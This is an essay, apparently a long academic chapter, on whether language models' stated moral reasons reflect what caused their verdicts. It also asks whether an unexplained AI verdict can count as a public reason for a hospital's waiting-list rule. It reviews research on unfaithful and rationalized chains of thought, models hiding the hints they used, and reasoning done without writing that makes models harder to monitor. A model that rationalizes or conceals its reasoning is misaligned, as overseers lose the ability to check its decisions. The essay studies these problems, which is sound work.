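Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, recount two well-known results. Turpin and colleagues (2023) showed that a chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before its answer, can systematically misrepresent what caused the answer while reading as a fluent justification of it. Until then, many people had hoped that such text would let them follow a model's thinking. Chen and colleagues (2025) found the same problem in models trained specifically to reason, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, which routinely wrote reasoning that did not reflect how they had reached their answers. This result shows that the problem persisted through one large change in how developers train models, but it does not show how common the problem is today, because those models led the field in 2025 and are now well behind the best.

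A model seems to leave less out of its stated reasoning when it has more to work out. Researchers can test this by adding a hint to a question and checking whether the model uses it and mentions it in its reasoning. Dhoot's *Where Does Hint Following and Concealment Arise?* reports that, across eleven models, the models readily followed simple hints, including incorrect ones. When a hint required computation, they had to write the computation out, so a reader could see them using the hint.

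Judging a short moral case may be more like responding to a simple hint than doing a computation. A model that has learned to react to the word "removed" can do so without any intermediate steps, so it need not write the reaction down. The eleven-model study did not test this inference from hints to ethics. If the inference is right, a chain of thought may be least likely to reveal how a model reached the quick judgments that intuitionists write about.

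*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) is more optimistic. It tests whether reading a model's explanations helps an observer predict the model's behaviour, as it should if the explanations reflect how the model decides. With five other models as the observers, the researchers found that explanations did help, but the benefit varied widely between kinds of decision. On the study's normalised scale, the gain was 42.8 percent for a set of diabetes cases, the highest of any dataset, and 6.0 percent for a set of moral dilemmas, the lowest. The moral set contains choices such as whether to let four men die by doing nothing or four women die by acting.

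About 15 percent of explanations from two small models misled all five observers into making the wrong prediction, as did about 7 percent of those from frontier models, the most capable of their time.

The low figure for moral dilemmas does not prove that the explanations were unfaithful, because if a model chooses between four men and four women more or less at random, no explanation could help anyone predict its next choice. The paper still connects its result with an earlier finding that models are less faithful on ethical issues. A hospital board would probably do better to trust a model's explanation of why it predicts that a transplant will fail than its explanation of why a rule is unjust.

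### Reasons given before and after deciding

The board's model gave its verdict first and its reasons second. Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, tested whether the order matters. They wrote 640 dilemmas in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and it must hit one of two groups. Each group had one to five members, described by gender, age, social status or fitness. The model being tested had to either reason step by step before choosing or choose first and then give its reasons.

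Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorted the reasons into 16 types. Eight types were consequentialist, meaning they concerned outcomes, such as saving the most lives, the most remaining years or the people with most to contribute. The other eight were deontological, meaning they concerned duties, rights and fairness, such as treating everyone equally or protecting the vulnerable. The researchers subtracted the deontological share of reasons from the consequentialist share, giving a gap from −1 (all deontological) to 1 (all consequentialist).

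| | Reasons first | Choice first |
|---|---|---|
| Gap, all dilemmas | 0.052 | 0.230 |
| Gap, dilemmas about age | 0.364 | 0.576 |
| Gap, dilemmas about gender | −0.143 | −0.003 |
| Gap, dilemmas about social status | −0.042 | 0.103 |
| Gap, dilemmas about fitness | 0.028 | 0.243 |
| How often the model saved the larger group | 0.792 | 0.641 |

About 62 percent of the models' reasons were consequentialist when they chose before reasoning, compared with about 53 percent when they reasoned first. Yet the models that chose first saved the larger group less often, although consequentialist reasoning might be expected to favor saving more lives. This may partly be because consequentialist reasons can cite outcomes other than the number of lives saved. For example, a model that has spared one doctor and killed five criminals can cite what the doctor will contribute to society. Samway and colleagues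 suggest that a model forced to choose immediately falls back on associations it learned in training, such as those with doctors or criminals, and then builds a consequentialist justification for its choice.

That would be rationalization, but the experiment cannot confirm it. Many of the choices changed when the models reasoned before choosing, so the two sets of reasons were partly defending different decisions. A cleaner comparison would use only the dilemmas in which a model chose the same group whether it reasoned before or after choosing.

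The researchers also examined how well the stated reasons predicted what the models chose. When reasons came first, models that appealed more often to the number of lives also saved the larger group more often, while models that gave some other reasons more often saved it less often. These correlations were much weaker when the reasons came after the decision. Samway and colleagues take this as a sign that reasoning before a decision is more faithful, but they make no claim about causes. The correlations compare whole models, so they do not establish that a particular reason led to a particular choice. One would also expect the difference because a model's earlier text is part of its input when it decides, so only a reason written before the verdict can influence it.

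The tilt towards duties may not apply to newer systems. Of six models trained to reason, five gave more consequentialist reasons than similar models that were only instructed to reason, and all six chose to save the larger group more often. Gemini's sorting was also imperfect, with about 85 percent of its labels correct on a sample that people had labelled by hand.

A board could ask for reasons before the verdict. Those reasons would probably have more bearing on the verdict, but the verdict itself might differ, since the order alone can change it. If Samway and colleagues are right about learned associations, a model that chooses first is acting on features it does not name. But the model could equally have both kinds of reason available and mention some on one occasion and others on another, in which case asking it again would bring out the rest.

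### Agreeing on the verdict and not on the principle

A model may give different reasons from most people even when its verdicts match theirs. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) selected 500 items from an existing ethics test, 100 from each of five areas. Three people and seven models judged each item and gave their reasons. The verdicts of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched those of the majority of the human annotators 88 to 89 percent of the time, about as often as the annotators agreed with one another.

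When people and models judged an act in an everyday case to be wrong, they chose from ten principles based on Audi's version of Ross's duties, including not causing harm, telling the truth, keeping promises, gratitude and respect. They could choose more than one, so the researchers measured the overlap between two judges by dividing the number of principles both chose by the number either chose. If one judge cites harm and respect and another cites harm and honesty, they share one of three principles, an overlap of 0.33. Other questions, such as whether an excuse was irrelevant or morally wrong, allowed only one answer, and for these the table shows how often pairs of judges agreed.

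| Grounds compared | People with people | Models with people | Frontier models with one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles in everyday cases | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| Principles in cases about duties and excuses | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| What is the matter with the excuse | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.77 |
| Why a treatment is or isn't deserved | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.76 |

The reasons given by models and people overlapped by 0.35, but people's reasons overlapped with each other's by only 0.42, so most of the difference between a model's reasons and a person's also exists between two people. People agreed about what was wrong but cited different principles, which is unsurprising when a single act can be harmful, disrespectful and dishonest at once. The figures comparing people with models also include four smaller open models, whose verdicts matched the majority less often.

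The models differ from people in a consistent direction. In one item, someone asked about paying cash at a toll booth says there is no need, "because I stole this car". Everyone rejected the excuse, but two of the three people said it was irrelevant to the toll, while all the models called the excuse morally wrong, responding to the theft instead. Across all the cases about excuses, people chose "irrelevant" most often, 37.9 percent of the time, and the frontier models chose "morally wrong" 57 percent of the time. People also cited promise-keeping more than any other principle in these cases. Models cited it far less and put more weight on harm, respect and justice.

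When reviewing the waiting-list rule, a model that responds to how bad a situation is overall may object to the rule because dying without an organ is terrible. But with too few organs, some patients will die without one under any rule, so this is not an objection to the waiting-list rule in particular.

Only five people annotated the items, all with a broadly Central European background, and the researchers tried only one form of instructions. They call what they compared "expressed moral grounds" and deny that it is evidence of what caused the models' answers. A model or a person could cite harm even if harm had made no difference to their answer. The experiment also used a fixed list, so it could not have recorded a model's reliance on a distinction that people have no concept for.

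### Moral ventriloquism

Kasat and colleagues suspect that models have learned how mature moral reasoning sounds without learning to reason that way, which they call moral ventriloquism. To look for it, they used the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral reasoning. At the lowest stages a person thinks about punishment and self-interest, in the middle about other people's expectations and society's rules, and at the top about social contracts and universal principles. The researchers gave 13 models six classic dilemmas, including whether to steal a drug for a sick wife, and had other models assign each answer to a stage.

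Answers at the top two stages made up 86 percent of the total. According to the paper, the typical figure for people is about 20 percent, and half of people reason at stage four, where rules and social order come first. Asking a model to think step by step, or to answer as a moral philosopher, made no significant difference. Each model also stayed at nearly the same stage across dilemmas, whereas people tend to move between stages.

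The models' reasons mostly matched their choices. But some models regularly gave arguments from the top two stages alongside choices that the researchers considered more typical of stages three and four. The mismatch was largest in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, and smallest in the large models trained to reason. Kasat and colleagues regard it as the most direct sign of ventriloquism, because a speaker whose choices came from its principles should not keep choosing against them.

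The evidence for this idea is weaker than its name implies. Kohlberg defined his stages by how people reason, not by what they decide. Someone can oppose stealing the drug for a stage-six reason or support it for a stage-two reason. It is therefore hard to say what makes a choice "stage three", and if that classification is doubtful, so is any mismatch between the stage of a choice and the stage of the reasoning given for it.

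The scale also makes it difficult to tell ventriloquism from ordinary success. Developers train models to talk about rights, dignity and avoiding harm, and such talk scores at Kohlberg's top stages. The judges were models with similar training, and no people checked their classifications. Kasat and colleagues acknowledge these problems. They offer one of their models, Qwen3-30B Coder, as a partial control, saying that it has had less moral training and scores lower. It did use less moral vocabulary, but its average stage was 5.33, higher than six of the other twelve models.

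Scoring at the same stage on every dilemma also doesn't mean giving the same answer, though the paper sometimes implies it does. A person who appealed to rights in all six dilemmas would get the same score each time, even if she was thinking about property in one and honesty in another. Ventriloquism remains a reasonable hypothesis, and as the researchers say, settling it would take evidence from inside the models. Models produce elevated moral language by default, so finding it in an explanation gives a board no reason to trust the explanation more.

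### How training could teach a model to rationalize

Kasat and colleagues describe an incentive that would produce rationalization. Suppose a model has judged a rule wrong mainly because the word "removed" appears in it, and produces two explanations for a rater to compare. One cites the apparent influence of the wording, and the other cites the dignity of patients. A rater who can't see inside the model can't tell that the first is accurate, and will probably find the second more thoughtful. Training then makes explanations like the second more likely.

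No one compares the explanation with the cause of the verdict at any point, so nothing in the process makes the two match. A model could learn to judge from one set of examples and to justify from another. It need not intend to deceive anyone, just as the students who said that their mothers used Tide did not.

Some of the earlier findings that Yu and colleagues cite are what one would expect from training models to please raters, though they could have other causes. People have rated models' moral justifications as comparable to or better than those of professional ethicists. Models have also adapted their justifications to the apparent identity of the person asking, and have endorsed abstract principles that their judgments of concrete cases did not follow.

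Explanations can remain informative when models are rewarded for writing good ones. *Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain of Thought* describes experiments in which researchers trained models with one reward for the final output and another for the reasoning text, on tasks such as tracking a series of coin flips. The researchers could predict from the pair of rewards whether a reader would still be able to learn from the text. If writing text that scores well also helps the model reach the right result, training strengthens useful and transparent reasoning. In the coin task, a model that records the coin's state after each flip scores better partly because its notes are true. Moral explanations rarely have that advantage, because there is no agreed answer for them to lead to, and an eloquent explanation can score well whether or not it contributed to the verdict.

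### Reasoning that never reaches the page

A model can misreport its reasoning in a chain of thought only if it writes one, and models increasingly solve hard problems without doing so. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from several organisations, recommended reading models' reasoning as one safety measure alongside others. It warned that the opportunity to do this might be fragile and asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect it. Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever were among its endorsers.

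The warning seems to have been justified. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026), published in December by the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had anticipated. A Chinese news report, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026), describes one of the tests, on mathematics problems. Without writing out any working, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best model tested before it could solve only those that would take such a student about six minutes.

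In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) studied what affects a model's ability to reason without writing anything down. This ability improves as the model gets better at predicting text in pretraining, and some changes to the network's design also improve it. Later stages of training can make models better at controlling what their written reasoning contains. The researchers call both abilities imperfect proxies for how hard a model is to monitor, but they expect monitoring to get harder as models become more intelligent.

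These are trends, and written reasoning is still useful. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that reading a model's reasoning catches more misbehaviour than watching only its actions. It also found that frontier models are generally but not perfectly monitorable, and that longer reasoning is usually easier to monitor.

If a model can do 40 minutes' worth of mathematics without writing anything down, it can presumably judge a two-sentence rule about missed appointments the same way. It may still be able to explain that judgment, just as someone who multiplies 17 by 24 in her head can usually say how she did it. But without a written record to check the model's later account against, the board will find it harder to tell whether the model has left a ground unsaid or cannot name it.

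### Whether models can describe themselves

A model may explain its verdict poorly because it has no access to what produced the verdict, or because it hasn't been trained to report what it can access. Training might help in the second case. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* sets out a method based on the same test that researchers use to catch unfaithful explanations. The test adds a factor to a question and checks whether the model's decision changes. An explanation counts as faithful if it mentions the factor when the decision changed and omits it when the decision stayed the same. A model therefore can't succeed by listing every detail in the question, because it would cite many factors that made no difference.

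This kind of training could help most with grounds that a model can state but doesn't. It could also help with features that the model fails to name, if some trace of their influence is available when it writes the explanation. But researchers can only train on changes they think of making, and a model might learn to spot which detail looks newly added instead of which one affected its verdict. The test also checks only whether a factor is mentioned, so a model could pass by correctly listing every feature that mattered without saying how they combined. To check a model's account of how it weighed those features, researchers need to know the real weights, for instance because they trained the model to apply them.

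*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) tests a training method that encourages a model's reasoning text to retain as much information as possible about its output. The researchers never tell the model which behaviour a monitor is looking for, so the training does not teach it to evade any particular monitor. The method largely restored monitorability in models that had lost it, including some that had learned to shorten their reasoning and some that had been under direct pressure from a monitor. It also made the behaviour of models that had not lost monitorability easier to predict on three safety tests.

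That is real progress for an overseer who wants to know what a model is about to do, but an ethics board needs to know the grounds for the model's verdict. The statement "This rule will strike me as wrong" would be an excellent predictor of the verdict without giving any grounds for it.

Another approach is to skip the model's own account and turn its internal activity into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues that such text explains a model only if it could fail a check that the text cannot influence. The paper notes that some older methods for explaining neural networks gave the same output even after researchers replaced the network's weights with random numbers, so those explanations could not have been about the network, even if they looked convincing. It proposes giving a description credit in proportion to how many correct predictions it makes about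 what the model would do in changed circumstances.

The board can use that standard without special equipment. Before it rewrites the rule again, it can describe 20 possible changes and ask the model which would alter its verdict. It can then try each change in a fresh conversation and count how many predictions were right. It should also ask a second model, given only the rule and the original verdict, to make predictions for the same 20 changes. Nisbett and Wilson found that people who explained their own reactions often did no better than outsiders guessing. If the second model predicts the verdicts as well as the first, the board has no evidence that the first model's predictions drew on any self-knowledge.

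A model might do well on such a test for features that people can describe and still have grounds for its verdicts that the test can't detect. The board can only propose changes it can put into words, and the model has to answer in words the board understands. If a verdict depended on a distinction for which people had no concept, the board might see that the predictions were wrong in some cases but not know what those cases had in common.

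## Can an unexplained moral verdict be a public reason?

After all these tests, the board may still have only the model's verdict that the rule is wrong. Suppose it drops the repaired waiting-list rule because of that verdict. A patient then waits four months longer for a transplant while organs go to people who keep missing appointments, and she asks the board why. The board can show her the model's answer and let her ask the model herself. Whether this gives her a reason depends on how public a reason has to be.

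### The bare verdict under three standards

An intelligible reason only has to count as a reason by the standards of the person who offers it. For a board member who has consulted the model for two years and has usually come to agree with its moral advice, the model's verdict is a reason to vote against the rule, much as a scriptural prohibition is for a religious colleague. A member who does not trust the model in this way cannot offer its verdict even as an intelligible reason, because nothing in his own outlook connects the model's answer with the rule being wrong.

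Passing this test achieves little. Philosophers who accept merely intelligible reasons usually hold a "convergence" view, on which a law is justified if every citizen has some reason to accept it, even if their reasons differ. The trusting member's reason supports the verdict for her and people like her, but it gives the waiting patient no reason to accept it. *Rescuing Public Reason Liberalism's Accessibility Requirement* rejects the intelligibility standard altogether. Badano and Bonotti write that when others confirm that person A's reasons are good by A's own standards, this amounts to "the public certifying that A's reasons are private".

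A convergence theorist might instead use the verdict as a veto. If one citizen has an intelligible objection to a coercive law, perhaps the state should hold back. But the hospital has no neutral option, since some patients lose their place under the rule and others wait longer without it. Laborde (2021), in *On the Parity between Secular and Religious Reasons*, points out that the same problem arises in war, where deciding not to use force can be as controversial as deciding to use it.

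To meet the accessible standard, the board's reason must pass a check against norms that everyone shares. The patient could try to apply these norms to the rule, but the verdict contains no details about the rule for her to examine. She could also apply them to the model by asking how often its verdicts on similar rules have been right.

People share standards for testing predictions, such as whether a transplant will fail. But Badano and Bonotti add that people must also agree on where a standard applies. Their example is natural theology, which tries to establish truths about God by reasoning alone. Many followers of Kant analyse concepts themselves but deny that such analysis can support any claim about the supernatural, so it is not a shared standard for arguments about God. Similarly, the patient could accept accuracy scores for predictions of transplant failure but deny that anyone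 can score the accuracy of moral verdicts. Unless people agree on what would show a verdict to be correct, an unexplained verdict is not accessible to her.

It also fails the shareable standard, but this matters less, because hardly any reason passes.

### Features without weights

A second model gives the board a fuller explanation: removal is permanent, patients have arranged their lives around their place on the list, and these considerations outweigh the organs the rule would save. But when the board asks how much more they count, the model's output doesn't provide an answer.

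Badano and Bonotti use a distinction from the philosopher Gerald Gaus to explain why public reason can tolerate this. Citizens could agree on:

1. a list of values that bear on a decision
2. a rough order of priority among those values
3. exact rates at which to trade one value against another.

If citizens had to agree at the third level and shared the same facts, they would have nothing left to disagree about, and every accessible reason would also be shareable. The accessible standard can therefore require agreement only at a fairly abstract level, so a judge who cannot state exact weights does not fail it.

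The patient can still look for gross errors, such as a verdict that ignores people like her, who wait longer when an organ is wasted. Rawls treated arguments about abortion this way, holding that an argument can be a public reason if it gives women's reproductive freedom somewhat less weight than others would like, but not if it virtually ignores that freedom.

| What the model gives the board | Intelligible? | Accessible? | Shareable? |
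|---|---|---|---|
| "This rule is wrong" | Only for someone who already trusts the model | No | No |
| "Permanent removal is too harsh, even though the rule saves organs" | Yes | Yes, unless it contains a gross error | The considerations perhaps, but not the weighing |

Intuitionists and particularists made the same distinction because they wanted the judge to have seen something about the case, whereas the purpose in public reason is to give other people something to check.

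### The case for admitting it

The best argument for accepting an unexplained verdict as a public reason comes from a debate about religion. The philosopher Christopher Eberle argues that secular moral convictions often rest on grounds no easier to assess than religious ones. Laborde examines his example of the British bombing of German cities early in the Second World War. John Rawls and Michael Walzer thought that a society facing annihilation may deliberately attack innocent civilians. Bishop George Bell and the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe condemned the bombing and defended an absolute prohibition on such attacks. Eberle traces their position to a belief in God's providence, on which people must obey the prohibition and trust God to prevent catastrophe.

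Both sides accept that a society may defend itself and that killing innocent people is terrible. The religious argument serves only to decide which consideration counts for more. Eberle argues that Rawls's way of deciding is just as "subjective and contentious", since reasonable people can accept both considerations and weigh them differently. He therefore thinks a religious weighing may settle the matter if a secular one may.

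Eberle's argument extends easily to AI, though he was not writing about it. Suppose the hospital board divides evenly. Every member agrees that wasted organs matter and that losing one's place forever is harsh. The chair breaks the tie because the harshness seems worse to her, and she cannot explain why. If she may settle the question this way, it is hard to see why the board should ignore a model's equally unexplained judgment.

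One response is that such a tie-break falls within public reason. Jonathan Quong, a prominent defender of Rawls's approach, interprets even disputes over abortion as reasonable disagreements about how much weight to give different political values. On his view, because the values are public, a decision that balances them is public too. Several critics, including Laborde, reply that Quong has not explained how people can weigh these values by appealing to political values alone. If the right to life and reproductive freedom conflict, some further reason has to determine which counts for more, and that reason is not public just because the two values are.

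I find no good answer to this criticism in the debate over Eberle's example.

The criticism looks sound. Defenders of public reason seem to have to permit some weighing that nobody can justify to everyone else.

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein offers a more practical argument. In the 1990s he described "incompletely theorized agreements", in which people agree on an outcome but not on the theory behind it. Three people may want to protect an endangered species, for instance, for different reasons: one thinks people have duties to nature, another fears for the stability of an ecosystem, and the third hopes the species will yield a medicine. Courts and committees could hardly work without such agreements. If seven board members can vote to drop the rule for seven different reasons, perhaps nobody needs to know the model's reason either.

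### Contested reasons and closed ones

Sunstein's agreements don't help the bare verdict much. Each supporter of the endangered species could tell the others their reason, and leaves out only the deeper theory. The model leaves out the reason itself, and unlike a board member, it has no vote that might count without one. Sunstein's account does allow the seven members to reject the rule on their own grounds without ever learning what led to the model's verdict.

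Laborde replies to Eberle that an argument can be contentious without being subjective. People who reject Rawls's defence of the bombing can dispute whether annihilation was imminent, whether the bombing would weaken German resolve, and whether the harm was proportionate. They can also reject its moral premise, and some secular philosophers have done so because they think nobody may kill the innocent, even to save their own lives. People can make any of these objections without first joining Rawls's school of thought.

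She calls such arguments "detachable" because people can assess them by ordinary standards of reasoning without accepting a whole system of belief. An argument from providence is not detachable, because to debate whether God would have protected a Britain that refused to bomb civilians, one must already believe that God exists, that people can discern some of his intentions, and that he intervenes in human affairs in certain ways. Laborde does not object to religious arguments as such, and she thinks natural theology is as detachable as most philosophy. She disagrees here with Badano and Bonotti, whose test she considers so strict that it would exclude much ordinary ethical argument.

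The bare verdict is even less detachable than the argument from providence. Believers can use scripture and tradition to argue with one another about what God wills. Two board members who both trust the model have nothing comparable to discuss once they have read its answer. They can vary the rule and see whether the answer changes, but then they are looking for a reason that its answer did not include.

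The chair who broke the tie is in a better position than the first model because her colleagues know which two considerations she was comparing. They can remind her of a patient who died while an organ went to waste, or ask whether she would judge a school's permanent expulsions the same way. So the parity argument succeeds only for the second model, whose output names the considerations it weighed. Even that model's weighing does not have the same authority as hers. The hospital appointed her to weigh such things and can remove her if she does it badly, while the model's weighing counts only if members agree with it on reflection.

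### A scientific result or a private experience

Governments routinely rely on climate science, even though most citizens cannot follow the scientists' arguments. If expert findings like these can be public reasons, perhaps a model's verdict can be one too.

Badano and Bonotti explain the status of science by the division of labour. Nobody has time to learn every subject, but an ordinary person who had spent her life differently could have learned enough climate science to tell whether someone had applied its methods without gross mistakes, even if she could not have done research herself. This makes the science accessible "in principle". It also helps that nearly everyone, including most religious believers, accepts that scientific methods work on the natural world. Badano and Bonotti base their account of these methods on the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who listed accuracy, consistency,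 broad scope, simplicity and fruitfulness as the qualities scientists look for in a theory. Scientists may share these standards even if they weigh them differently.

Badano and Bonotti limit this defence by agreeing with the philosopher Kevin Vallier that we should not credit people with reasons based on information they could not have collected. This rules out attributing a reason that depends on Einstein's physics to Newton, but not to a lawyer today, who could have studied Einstein instead of law.

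However much the waiting patient studied, they could not read an argument against the rule from a model's billions of weights. Researchers can trace some of what influences an answer, and their methods are as accessible as other science, but the causes they find are not objections to the rule.

Laborde admits that science is awkward for her view. Only trained climatologists can meaningfully debate detailed climate scenarios, so a good deal of science fails her test of accessibility. She concludes only that philosophers have more work to do on the place of experts in a democracy, not that governments should treat science like an appeal to providence. A defender of the bare verdict could take some encouragement from this. But if science deserves an exception, the reason is presumably its record of success and the ability of scientists to correct one another, and the model's verdicts on hospital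 rules have no such record or process of correction.

The verdict also differs from a private experience because other people can test it. If a board member says that she felt in prayer that the rule was wrong, nobody else can examine that feeling. But anyone with access to the model can ask it the same question a hundred times, reword the rule, and publish the results. The verdict is therefore like a reading from an uncalibrated instrument. Everyone can see the reading, but people disagree about whether it measures anything.

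Peters (2024) argues in *Living with Uncertainty* that people sometimes expect too much certainty from AI used in science. Scientists always risk being wrong when they generalize from limited observations, even without a computer, so they need not reject an opaque system's output because they are somewhat uncertain about what determined it. He also thinks that explanation tools can supply public justifications for such outputs. This view is reasonable for empirical findings, which later observations can confirm or refute, but the waiting-list verdict makes no prediction that observations could test.

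### Must public bodies explain their algorithms?

Philosophers have debated whether institutions may act on the outputs of systems that nobody can explain. Most of the debate concerns tools that score or predict, such as a bank's credit model. Binns (2017), in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, imagines a bank that automatically rejects a loan application. When the applicant asks for a justification, the bank might cite the past success of its machine learning methods, or even divine providence. Accountability becomes an empty formality if the bank's standards always prevail, but letting the applicant's standards always prevail would allow anyone to block even an accurate and fair system. Binns therefore wants the bank to justify the system by standards that all reasonable people could accept.

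Binns writes that when a decision-maker can say only that a neural network produced the decision, "we may decide that their justification fails by default". He does not make this a firm rule. Sometimes people need to know what goal a system serves more than how it works, as with a search engine that ranks results by popularity instead of authenticity.

He also borrows an example from the philosopher David Estlund to test whether reliability is enough. Even if the Pope had direct access to God's will, it would not follow that a state may coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine, because atheists can reasonably doubt that he has such access. Similarly, a model could be right about every hospital rule and its verdicts would still not justify anything to patients who reasonably doubted it. The example is less persuasive if people can check the record, since an atheist who had watched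 the Pope make a thousand correct predictions might have less reason to doubt him.

Jocelyn Maclure (2021) draws the strictest conclusion from public reason. Da Silva (2023) reports in *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence* that Maclure thinks organisations should be "legally obliged to demonstrate the capacity to explain and justify" algorithmic decisions that affect people's wellbeing, rights and opportunities. Maclure accepts that people often cannot explain their own decisions either, but argues that courts, appeals and administrative reviews make up for this by producing reasons others can examine, and that no such institutions exist for the inner workings of a neural network.

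Da Silva agrees that we should look at institutions but thinks they support the opposite conclusion. Doctors prescribed lithium and aspirin for a long time without knowing how they worked, and a series of checks made this acceptable. A new medical tool in a country like Canada may have to pass clinical trials, a safety review, and an assessment of whether public money should pay for it, and meet professional guidelines on its use. These checks give the public reasons for permitting the tool, which is all that public reason requires. Da Silva imagines a tool that performs well for years across many different populations. Then an analysis of which inputs drove its recommendations produces results that look bizarre. He would investigate further but leave the tool in use, because withdrawing it would harm patients.

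This argument is persuasive for a tool that predicts failed transplants, because the hospital can count the transplants that fail. It is much less persuasive for a moral verdict, because no trial measures whether a rule is wrong. The hospital could compare how many patients die with and without the rule, but that would test a prediction about deaths, not the moral verdict. Da Silva also limits his main claim to lower-risk tools, and deciding who may stay on a transplant list is not low-risk.

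Da Silva discusses rationing separately, using a framework by Norman Daniels and James Sabin. Under this framework, decisions must be public, they must rest on relevant considerations that those affected can be expected to accept, people must be able to appeal, and regulation must guarantee all this. Da Silva thinks unexplained AI can meet these conditions. But the bare verdict has trouble meeting the second condition, since it gives the patient no consideration to accept, and she could say little on appeal except that she disagreed.

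Testing the model alone would not be enough, because people decide what to do with its output. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (Buijsman, 2026) describes an experiment in which 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates with help from an AI system. Recruiters with an 85 percent accurate system did worse than those with a 75 percent accurate one, apparently because they made less effort. In another experiment, people trying to spot deceptive hotel reviews scored 55.5 percent alone and 53.9 percent with a system that was right 86 percent of the time. They mostly kept their own answer when the system disagreed. A board with a well-tested moral adviser could likewise make too little effort or ignore good advice.

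### Justifying the decision instead of the machine

Buijsman concludes that people need to be able to explain only the final decision. An opaque system may help them reach it, provided they can defend it without referring to the system. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, reach a similar position by separating motivating reasons, which moved an agent to act, from normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. They think explanation tools are presented as giving motivating reasons but give normative reasons at most. They argue that normative reasons are enough for justification.

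One of their examples is an algorithm that allocates donated organs. Explaining how it works would not show whether it distributes the organs fairly. They imagine a transparent algorithm that weighs all the right factors but lowers the chance of fair treatment for patients who drive red sports cars. Everyone could understand this algorithm perfectly and would trust it less as a result. Likewise, the hospital board could know exactly what caused its model's verdict and still need an argument about whether the rule is justified.

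This bears on the board's most promising method, which was to change the rule until the verdict changed. In the invented figures from the earlier test, the model mostly stopped classifying the rule as wrong once removed patients could regain their old place, so the board learned how to change the verdict. In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk warns about explanations of this sort, which tell people what to change to get a different result. Suppose a child protection algorithm tells parents that they could keep their child if they moved house. They can act on this, but they cannot examine why moving matters or whether the demand is fair, and the stakes leave them little choice. Pamuk argues that this increases the state's power over them even as it helps them get what they want.

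If the board rewrites its rules until the model's verdict is favorable, it gives the model a similar power over the hospital. Pamuk thinks the public needs justifications of the whole system that people can understand, that appeal to values, and that show how benefits and burdens fall across the population. For the waiting list, that would mean a public argument about whether people who miss two appointments should lose their place permanently, and who would wait longer if they didn't. The board can use the discovery about permanence to start that argument, but not to replace it.

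### The double standard

A board member might object that human judgment isn't examined as severely as AI judgment. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) make this objection about algorithms in general in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*. People who assess loans or the risk of reoffending rely on hunches and first impressions, often misidentify their own motives, and make up reasons afterwards. The paper quotes a researcher who thinks a well-dressed applicant has a better chance of a loan than "an unshaven, dishevelled bloke". Officials still satisfy the public with a few sentences that name and defend the decisive factor. Zerilli and colleagues think machines should provide explanations of that kind, in terms of something like beliefs and aims, and that describing their inner workings usually wouldn't help.

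This supports only the second model, whose answer about permanence is as good as many officials' answers. According to the paper, "I don't like Auckland" is a perfectly good reason not to move there but would be unacceptable in a public decision. A human official who told the patient only that the rule was wrong would fail by the same standard, so rejecting the first model's bare verdict is not a double standard.

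*Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence in medicine* adds that people can often work out an official's reasons even when the official cannot.

Officials follow professional and social norms that other people know, which can help outsiders reconstruct their reasons. According to the paper, there is no obvious reason to prefer an explanation we are given to one we find ourselves. Language models have absorbed many of the same norms from human writing, so outsiders may sometimes be able to reconstruct their reasons too. But outsiders can be less sure that they have found the right norm for a model, since training can also produce dispositions that no human community has.

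Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, has a different reply to the double-standard argument. When people give a reason, they often commit themselves to acting on it afterwards. Suppose a recruiter says she rejected an applicant for lack of experience. Even if that was untrue when she said it, her colleagues will call her inconsistent if she then hires someone with no experience. This gives her an incentive to make experience count from now on, so giving the explanation makes it more accurate.

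Peters supports this with follow-ups to experiments like the one with the altered questionnaires. In one, people who had defended choosing a face they had not chosen tended to pick that face when they chose again later. In another, people who had justified a political opinion falsely attributed to them were especially likely to still hold it a week later. He also argues that people must be fairly consistent with their stated reasons because others seldom accuse them of inconsistency. That is weaker evidence, since colleagues rarely see enough of someone's decisions to notice.

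He contrasts people with separate explanation tools, which approximate an opaque system and list the factors that seem to matter. If such a tool reports that a system predicts reoffending from age when it really uses ethnicity, the system keeps using ethnicity until a programmer notices, because the tool cannot change it.

A language model produces both the verdict and the explanation, so the contrast is less sharp. Within a conversation, the reasons it has written become input that can influence its later answers. They have no effect on a new conversation unless someone supplies them again, because writing them does not change the model's weights. The model also has no colleagues whose good opinion it could lose, although its developer does. Developers could train a model to judge in line with the reasons it gives. The hospital could also store those reasons and include them in every later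 request, but then the hospital would be the one holding the model to them.

Peters's argument therefore still identifies a difference between people and language models, but that difference depends on how people build and use the models. The board could measure it by asking the model for its reasons about one rule, submitting 30 other rules, half in the same conversation and half in new ones, and counting how often the verdicts fit those reasons. The evidence so far is not encouraging, because the board's model kept its verdict when its stated reasons no longer applied.

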